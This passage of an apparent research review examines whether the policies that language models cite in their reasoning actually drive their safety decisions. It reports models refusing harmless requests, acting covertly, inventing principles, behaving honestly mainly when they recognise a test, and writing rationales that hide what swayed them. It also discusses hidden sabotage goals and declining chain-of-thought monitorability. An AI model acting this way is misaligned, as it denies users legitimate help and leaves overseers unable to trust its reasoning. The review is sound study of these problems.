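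The experiment used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Each cell below gives the model's normal accuracy, followed by the percentage of changes that led to a wrong answer:

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
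| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

In all three models, changes to the written reasoning caused more wrong answers on the question sets that the model found harder. The kind of change could explain part of this, since only GSM8K had altered numbers. The researchers therefore tested the missing combinations of change and question set on Gemma. False statements in the GSM8K solutions led to a wrong answer in only 6.5 percent of cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5 percent on the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Altered numbers had much less effect on BIG-Bench Hard's counting problems (16.2 percent) and logic problems (18.9 percent), probably because the numbers were often irrelevant to the solution.

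The paper's regression attributes 98.8 percent of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8 percent to the kind of change. That split probably overstates the effect of difficulty, because the regression treats multistep arithmetic as a separate difficulty level. A comparison within MMLU is more convincing, because all the questions have the same format and received the same kinds of change. Across 29 subjects, the share of changes that led Gemma to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

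However, global facts tests recall, so its difficulty can't come from needing many steps. Gemma may have learned too little about the subject to override a confident false statement. The text would still affect the answer, but by supplying a false claim rather than by holding a calculation that doesn't fit in the layers. Some of the correct answers in hard subjects were probably also lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could overturn. The paper partly addresses this possibility by reporting that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words than continuations that ignored the change.

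The automatic labels also exaggerate the trend. When two people checked a random sample, they put the share of wrong answers caused by the changes at 0 percent for GSM8K, 15 percent for MMLU and 24 percent for BIG-Bench Hard. The automatic labels gave the same order, but put BIG-Bench Hard at 44 percent.

On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the changes misled the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 much less often than the other two, even though it normally got far fewer of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right. The paper suggests that training in reasoning made this model more likely to check its own steps. It is the closest of the three to the models that cite policies, but the researchers changed steps in the worked answer it writes after its chain of thought, when it may already have chosen its final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone changed a step in the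 chain of thought itself.

Earlier steps had more influence than later ones. Changes a quarter of the way through the reasoning led Gemma to a wrong answer in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for changes three quarters of the way through. If policy reasoning works the same way, a clause a model quotes just before its verdict should usually matter less than one it quotes near the start.

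### Following a safety signal through the reasoning

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted errors into reasoning about safety and watched the effect on hidden states. Their method, Concept Walk, starts with pairs of safe and unsafe requests that are similar in wording. The difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds gives a safety direction, *v*. For each step *s* of the reasoning, the team averaged the hidden states of its tokens into a single list $h_s$ and calculated

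$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v) = \frac{h_s \cdot v}{\lVert h_s \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A higher value means the hidden states at that step are more like those for an unsafe request, regardless of the words in the text.

The team applied this to Qwen3-4B with requests for music playlists. They inserted a flawed step halfway through each chain of thought. They called a case hard if the error changed the model's decision and easy if the model recovered. The safety signal stayed changed for many steps in the hard cases but soon returned to its earlier course in the easy ones.

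In one hard case, a user wanted recommendations for classic rock. The experimenters inserted a reasoning step that called the request "violative" and concluded that the model shouldn't answer. Qwen3-4B then wrote that it shouldn't answer "according to the guidelines", and it prepared to decline. No sensible guideline forbids a list of rock songs, so the model seems to have cited guidelines to support a verdict that the experimenters had supplied. When they inserted a similar step into reasoning about a playlist for a bar crawl, the model wrote that this was a common request and continued with the playlist.

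The two requests seem equally easy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "hard" in their study means the model appeared to use its reasoning, not that the task was difficult. The study therefore isn't evidence that written reasoning matters more when a task is difficult. The classic rock case is a small piece of evidence that written reasoning can control a decision that shouldn't have needed deliberation. The cases were chosen because the decision had changed, so it is unsurprising that the signal stayed changed too. The study adds information about timing, but only for one small model, and the team computed the safety direction with the model's reasoning mode switched off.

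### Simple and complicated rules

None of these experiments changed a citation of a particular clause, so applying their results to policies is an inference. Suppose a drug-information service gives a model a policy with four clauses. Clause 1 forbids helping anyone to harm another person. Clause 2 forbids advice on doses above the maximum on the label. Clause 3 exempts verified clinicians from clause 2, and clause 4 withdraws that exemption if the patient is under 18.

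One user asks how to poison a neighbor. Clause 1 forbids this, but almost any model with safety training would refuse without reading the policy. Another user, a verified clinician, asks in December 2026 about exceeding the maximum dose for a patient born in March 2009. To apply the policy, the model has to see that clause 2 covers the request, find the exception in clause 3, work out that the patient is 17 and apply clause 4. If the patient were born in March 2008 instead, the model should answer.

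If the difficulty hypothesis holds for rules, the two requests should give different results:

| Test | Poisoning request | Dose request |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the hidden state before the reasoning | It predicts a refusal | It can't distinguish the 2008 version from the 2009 version |
| Make the model answer without reasoning | It refuses | It is right about as often as a guess |
| Change what the reasoning says about the clause | It still refuses | Its decision changes to match |

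A serious reason to doubt the predictions for the dose request is that a model can refuse any request without working anything out, whereas a quick guess will nearly always fail on a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. If a complicated case looks risky, the model may just refuse, cite clause 2 and never consider the exception. Some safety models did something similar when they still called content unsafe after researchers had removed the rule it violated. A model needs written reasoning to get such difficult cases right, but it can still reach a decision without it.

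Even if the reasoning determines the model's decision on the dose request, the sentence that gives the patient's age might be what matters, and the citation of clause 4 might have no effect.

To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could write requests under a single policy that take one to four steps to resolve. At each level, the policy should allow half of the requests and forbid the other half, and all the requests should sound equally alarming. The experimenter would first measure how often the model decides correctly without reasoning. They would then let the model reason, replace the sentence that applies a clause of the policy with one the model might have written, and let the model continue from there. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements will change more decisions at the levels where the model does worse without reasoning.

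The replacements should favor permission as often as refusal, because an uncertain model might refuse after any change to its reasoning. The experimenter would also need to replace irrelevant sentences of the same length for comparison. If changing the clause had no more effect than changing an irrelevant sentence, even on the four-step requests, the hypothesis would be wrong about rule citations.

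### Current frontier models

Models need written reasoning for fewer problems than they used to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing. Some of these tasks required the model to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't write its working elsewhere in the reply.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same in its own tests. Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that other properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening as well. In the accompanying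 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

The dose request takes far fewer steps than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model like Astra may well be able to decide it before writing anything, so results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are a poor guide to whether the rules Astra cites affect its decision. But even if Astra can decide before writing, it may not always do so when it writes out its reasoning.

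A new design may explain the change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", a design also known as a looped transformer. Such a model passes its hidden states through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token, which increases *D* without producing text. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra (2026) nor *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes Astra as having this design.

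The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a separate statement by Pachocki that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much depth looping could have added, though it doesn't settle whether the models use looping. Doubling the depth is a small change compared with writing a thousand tokens, which multiplies the number of possible steps by about a thousand.

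In the essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Better pretraining, the initial stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, has made them much more capable without written reasoning. None of these reasons concerns architecture, and only the last follows directly from the difficulty hypothesis.

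OpenAI also measured how much an outside reader can learn from Astra's reasoning under ordinary conditions. Another model read the chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less. It often left out the relevant evidence or wrote almost nothing. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

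In two of the tests, one involving patients' opinions on health questions and the other destructive actions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. A policy citation could mislead a reader in the same way if a user's tone shifted the decision and the reasoning mentioned only a policy clause.

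In the test on patients' opinions, Astra's final answers were more open about the influence than its reasoning was, and they acknowledged it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's final answers did. The shift was in how often Astra gave each answer across many runs. Some of its answers would have been the same without OpenAI's change, and in those runs the rationale may have been accurate.

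## Can training or system design make the cited rule govern the decision?

Researchers have tried to bring models' decisions into line with the rules they cite by training models on written principles, rewarding reasoning that matches how a model decides, and having ordinary software compute the verdict. Training on principles has clearly changed what models do, but there is little evidence that it makes their decisions depend on the principles they cite. Software can be designed so that the verdict depends on the rule, but a language model usually still has to read the facts and translate the rule for the software.

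### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research published a study of training against scheming, announced in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They used deliberative alignment, which teaches models to recall written policies, to train o3 and o4-mini on rules against deceptive and covert actions. The training covered a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. They then ran 26 evaluations of other kinds of misbehavior, such as sabotage and deliberately poor performance on tests.

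Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions fell after training from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Such a large drop on unfamiliar tests is good evidence that the training changed the models' behavior, but weaker evidence that the principles they cited caused the change. In some of the remaining failures, a model reasoned about the rules and acted covertly anyway. In very rare cases, models made up principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

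The models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, with the share of samples rising from 2.3 to 4.5 percent in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent in o4-mini. Counterfactual tests that changed whether o3's reasoning contained such remarks showed that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. A model that cites the rule against deception could therefore be behaving honestly because it has recognized a test.

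A rough calculation limits how much of the drop the explicit remarks can explain. Suppose every o3 sample with such a remark would otherwise have contained a covert action. The rate after training would then be 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9 percent, still far below the 13 percent before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8 percent, compared with 8.7 before training, so the remarks could account for more than half of the drop. But these figures miss any case where a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

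In a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capabilities rather than safety, the share of samples with explicit remarks about being evaluated also rose, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. To attribute a decision to a cited principle, experimenters would need to change the principle while keeping the model's awareness of being tested the same. They could train two copies of a model on specifications that differ in a single rule and compare them on tasks that neither copy treats as a test.

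In another experiment, the team gave o4-mini a known reason to break the rules by training it to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model consistently followed the principles, but the team still found cases where it broke them in favor of the hidden goal. The team also trained an anti-scheming version of o4-mini on more capability tasks, such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, but it began to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules.

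### Safety methods that add reasoning

If safety training made models consult their rules more carefully, they should comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested nine safety methods on the four open models whose refusals they had predicted from the first token. Three methods insert text while the model reasons, such as a short safety primer at the start or a reminder when the model seems close to deciding. The other six retrain the model, one of them using the STAR-1 examples of reasoning that cites rules.

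None of the 36 combinations of method and model reduced both kinds of mistake. In 32 of them, the model refused more harmless requests than before. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that a model complied with, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that it refused:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SafePath (inserts a safety primer) | 68.2 / 13.5 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
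| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe (trains on the model's own safety reasoning) | 30.9 / 44.6 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO (rewards safety analysis that fits the level of risk) | 34.7 / 35.0 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

Training on the same STAR-1 policies and examples made Qwen3-8B much more cautious and gpt-oss-20b much less cautious, and the two models ended up with very different refusal rates. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, and the STAR-1 training may have overwritten some of its effects.

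In some cases, the safety gain was larger than the rise in refusals of harmless requests. RAPO, for example, lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points and raised its refusal rate on harmless ones by 29 points. However, Qwen3-8B initially complied with nearly everything, so a general increase in caution could produce this difference even if the model got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

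Ri and colleagues also repeated their test of passages in which the reasoning switches between complying and refusing. The methods that insert text mostly reduced these switches, including those that affected the outcome. With SafePath, for example, the number of switches that affected the outcome fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per chain of thought in Olmo-3-7B-Think. But in gpt-oss-20b, inserting reminders raised this number from 0.09 to 0.13.

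Retraining a model on its own reasoning reduced influential switches as well. Retraining on reasoning from outside sources, as STAR-1 does, reduced the total number of switches but left about as many influential ones. A larger share of the remaining switches were therefore influential, which is weak evidence that the text had more influence. But switches are only one form of deliberation, and a model can apply a rule carefully without switching.

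### What remains of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang studied why models can learn safety reasoning and still give unsafe answers. They trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on policy-based reasoning written by seven reasoning models. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful test prompt. Many prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from a trained model drew safe ones more than half the time when sampled again. The unsafe responses usually still contained reasoning. The same prompt and learned policies could therefore lead to either a safe or an unsafe answer, so the training had made safe answers more likely but had not guaranteed them.

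To see where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model with the version before safety training. They fed the same prompt and response to both and measured how similar their hidden states were at the last token:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h_{\text{trained}} \cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}.$$

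Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity. Keeping only the least similar of the eight responses reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks, but it also lowered mathematics scores by about 8 percent and general knowledge scores by about 11 percent. The method also improved safety in models that had been through a further stage of reinforcement learning, but it did little for models with ordinary instruction training.

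Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe responses to habits that survive from the original model. That is plausible, but similar hidden states alone can't establish it. Safety training mostly changes how a model handles refusals, so hidden states might differ more from the original model's during a refusal than during a compliant answer, whatever produced that answer. The training was also more than superficial, since deliberative alignment cut the success rate of an attack that kept rewording its requests from 68 to 18 percent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

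### Training the reasoning to describe the decision

A developer can make a model's reasoning match its decisions by making the decisions follow the reasoning or by making the reasoning describe the decisions accurately. Hase and Potts (2026) take the second approach in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method rewards reasoning that helps an observer predict what the model would do on a different input.

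The main version uses cues, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer. A model answers a two-option question once with the cue and once without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the reasoning and answer that followed, and predicts the answer without the cue. If $x$, $r$ and $y$ are the original input, reasoning and answer, $x'$ is the altered input and $y'$ is the model's actual answer to it, the reasoning counts as faithful when the simulator $g$ gets the prediction right:

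$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x, r, y, x') = y', \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it states the cue's influence. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The labels come from the model's own behavior, as in CREDIT, the method that trained models to credit users' suggestions.

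In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think the answer is no. Without that remark, gpt-oss-120b answers yes. With it, the model answered no both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning treated the matter as minor and didn't give the user's opinion as a reason for the answer. After training, it first argued for yes and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

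Hase and Potts score the simulator with the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influential cues it detects and the share of non-influential cues it correctly leaves alone. On a set of logic questions, training raised the detection rate for gpt-oss-120b from 12 to 87 percent, with under 3 percent false alarms. The score after training was therefore at least

$$\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} \approx 0.92.$$

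Across four sets of questions, the score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. The training also worked for cues it hadn't included, and it beat instructing the models to reason faithfully. Explaining the test to Qwen3-235B helped somewhat, but CST scored 25 points higher than the best prompt.

The gains were much smaller when the altered input was a related question, such as one asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy then rose by about 2 points. On legal questions and one set of ethical questions, even this gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53 to 57 percent on these cues,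 compared with 34 to 72 percent on cues in favor of an answer. Training on either cues or related questions did not help with the other.

Hase and Potts used legal questions that involve rules, but they altered only a cue or the whole question, so they didn't test whether a cited rule affected an answer. The same method could work for policies if a developer ran each request with and without a particular clause and rewarded reasoning that let the simulator predict both decisions. CST would probably need training examples with this kind of change, because it didn't carry over from one kind of change to another. Policies may also be hard because they often contain phrases such as "must not" and "unless", and Hase and Potts suspect that negation made the cues against an answer hard.

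Even if training made a model report its reasons accurately every time, its decisions would stay the same. The model might learn to write that it is refusing a request because the request sounds alarming, although clause 4 of its rules allows the request. That report would be very useful to someone checking the model, but clause 4 still wouldn't govern the refusal.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

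*Why2Speak* tries the other approach, rewarding a model when its decision depends on its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the decision is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is right and finishing the reasoning did not change it,} \\ 1.3 & \text{if it is right and finishing the reasoning did change it.} \end{cases}$$

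The training procedure tests whether finishing the reasoning changed the decision by cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model decide at that point.

The extra reward did not measurably change faithfulness. On a measure of decision quality from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training that rewarded only correct decisions, and 0.549 after training with the extra reward. These differences were no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

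The paper attributes this to the same format effect that complicated its truncation tests. The model could earn the bonus by making its decision depend on whether any reasoning was present, regardless of what the reasoning said. A reward that used neutral filler text as a control could avoid this. This kind of training also scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt, so when all eight attempts made the same wrong decision, they all earned zero and the model had nothing to learn from.

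Probe results for the original model were more encouraging. A probe applied before the model reasoned predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation's text alone. A probe applied after the reasoning reached 0.976. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning, although the later probe may just be picking up what the model had written. In a version trained to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the prompt almost perfectly (0.997). That version also made better decisions, scoring 0.620, so having reasoning to inspect meant accepting worse decisions.

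The conversations in the experiment called for five types of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. After training with the faithfulness reward, the model's reasoning named the right type 47 percent of the time, up from 38 percent, with no sign that the reasoning had become more faithful. The experiment didn't involve rules, but a model could likewise learn to cite the right clause more often without relying on it any more.

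Training on the same case under rules that require opposite verdicts addresses the problem more directly, because a model can't get both verdicts right just by recognizing the case. The small image model that Song and colleagues trained this way got both verdicts right much more often than the best general-purpose model they tested. This is the clearest case of training that makes verdicts depend on a supplied rule, though it doesn't show that the model's explanations affect its verdicts.

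### Computing the verdict from explicit conditions

Putting a rule in the prompt may have little effect on a model's decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested models on matching patients to clinical trials, where information is often missing. A written policy specified how to handle the gaps. The models made the decision the policy required in 63 to 70 percent of cases without seeing the policy, and in 65 to 68 percent with it in the prompt. Agreement reached only 71 to 81 percent even when a separate step had already applied the policy to each missing item.

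The paper's own system, VERDICT, doesn't let a language model make the final decision. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions.
2. A language model looks up each condition in the patient's record. If the record doesn't settle it, the policy may supply a default value, and otherwise the condition stays open.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, computes the verdict. A related solver finds the smallest set of recorded or assumed facts whose change would reverse it. The paper calls these the pivotal conditions.
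4. A language model writes an explanation from the results. It cannot change the verdict.

The paper proves that such a procedure is self-faithful, meaning that changing the pivotal conditions it reports always reverses its verdict. If *d*(*x*) is the verdict in case *x*, δ is the set of pivotal conditions and CF(*x*, δ) is the same case with those conditions changed, then

$$d(\text{CF}(x, \delta)) \neq d(x).$$

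The proof is short because the solver finds δ by searching for a change that reverses the verdict. Other changes to the same fact may not reverse it. If a trial rejects a patient for being 17, it will still reject the patient if the age is changed to 16.

Suppose a city offers a travel grant to residents who are employed or studying. With *R* for resident, *E* for employed and *S* for student, the rule is

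$$\text{approve} = R \land (E \lor S),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Here is how it applies to two applicants:

| Applicant | Resident | Employed | Student | Verdict | Smallest change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | Approved | Ana stops being a resident, or stops being employed |
| Ben | No | No | No | Rejected | Ben becomes a resident and also becomes employed or a student |

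A letter telling Ben only that the grant is for residents would cite a real rule that he fails to meet, but moving to the city would not change the verdict. The solver avoids this mistake because it looks for a complete set of changes.

In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar example with residency and employment to show that the same evidence can be decisive in one case and irrelevant in another. For each condition, they compute the verdict if it were satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. For Ana's residency, the three verdicts are approval, rejection and insufficient evidence. For Ben's, the verdict is rejection all three times, so an error about where he lives wouldn't affect the outcome.

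The INTERPACT system uses these calculations only to train a language model. The trained model then reads a case and judges whether changing a given piece of evidence could change the decision, with no solver to guarantee the answer. It was right in 68.3 percent of 207 test cases, compared with 63.8 percent for the best alternative. Always answering "no" would have scored 58.9 percent. The system could help people decide which evidence to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to certify that a cited condition determined a verdict.

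### Errors before the solver runs

VERDICT's guarantee covers the translated rule, which may differ from the written one. Suppose the language model translates "employed or studying" as "employed and studying". The solver then rejects Ana and reports that becoming a student would reverse the verdict. Changing her record to show that she is a student does reverse it, so the system passes the self-faithfulness test even though the rule it applied differs from the city's.

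The VERDICT researchers checked 348 translated criteria and found 94.3 percent fully correct. They separately counted incomplete number ranges, such as "aged 18 to 65" becoming "at least 18", and found them in at least 4 of the 40 trials. In a test on 363 patient-trial pairs, translation errors changed 10 verdicts, including one in which "or" had become "and".

Missing information accounted for 31 of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments. In an example from another data set, VERDICT found a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lungs. His record described suggestive symptoms, but the only entry requirement it confirmed was his age. VERDICT listed the diagnosis among the items to confirm later, so a reader could see that it had been assumed, but the decision still depended on it.

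To test whole systems, the researchers rewrote the records of rejected patients so that the stated obstacles no longer applied, then reran each system. VERDICT reversed its decision in 84.3 percent of cases, compared with 26.6 to 65.0 percent for systems in which a language model made the decision. VERDICT fell short of 100 percent because a language model had to rewrite each record and another had to read it.

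VERDICT's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. A clinician reviewed 15 of its rewritten records and judged only seven valid. After correction for this kind of error, the estimated rate is 80.9 percent for VERDICT (95 percent interval 56.0 to 95.0) and 72.7 percent for the best of the other systems (65.0 to 82.3). A low rate also doesn't prove that a system's stated reasons had no effect. Like the letter to Ben, a system may give one real obstacle and omit another that is enough for rejection by itself.

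Neither VERDICT nor INTERPACT has been applied to refusals, but the drug-information policy from the previous section shows how that could work. Let *H* mean that the request would help someone harm another person, *M* that it concerns a dose above the maximum, *V* that the user is a verified clinician and *U* that the patient is under 18. With ¬ for "not", the four clauses become

$$\text{refuse} = H \lor \big(M \land (\lnot V \lor U)\big).$$

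For the clinician asking about a 17-year-old, *H* is false and the other three are true, so the software refuses the request. If the patient were 18, the software would allow it. The system could check *V* against its user accounts and calculate *U* from the date of birth.

*H* is different because a language model has to judge whether it is true. If alarming wording leads the model to mark *H* as true, the software will refuse and correctly report that clause 1 required it. The cited rule then governs the verdict, but the wording determined whether the rule applied. A model given the whole policy could also decide to refuse first and then fill in the conditions to match.

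A developer could reduce that risk by having the model judge each condition separately, without showing it the policy or the verdict that would follow. The developer could then reword requests in bland terms, without changing their substance, to test whether the wording still affects *H*.
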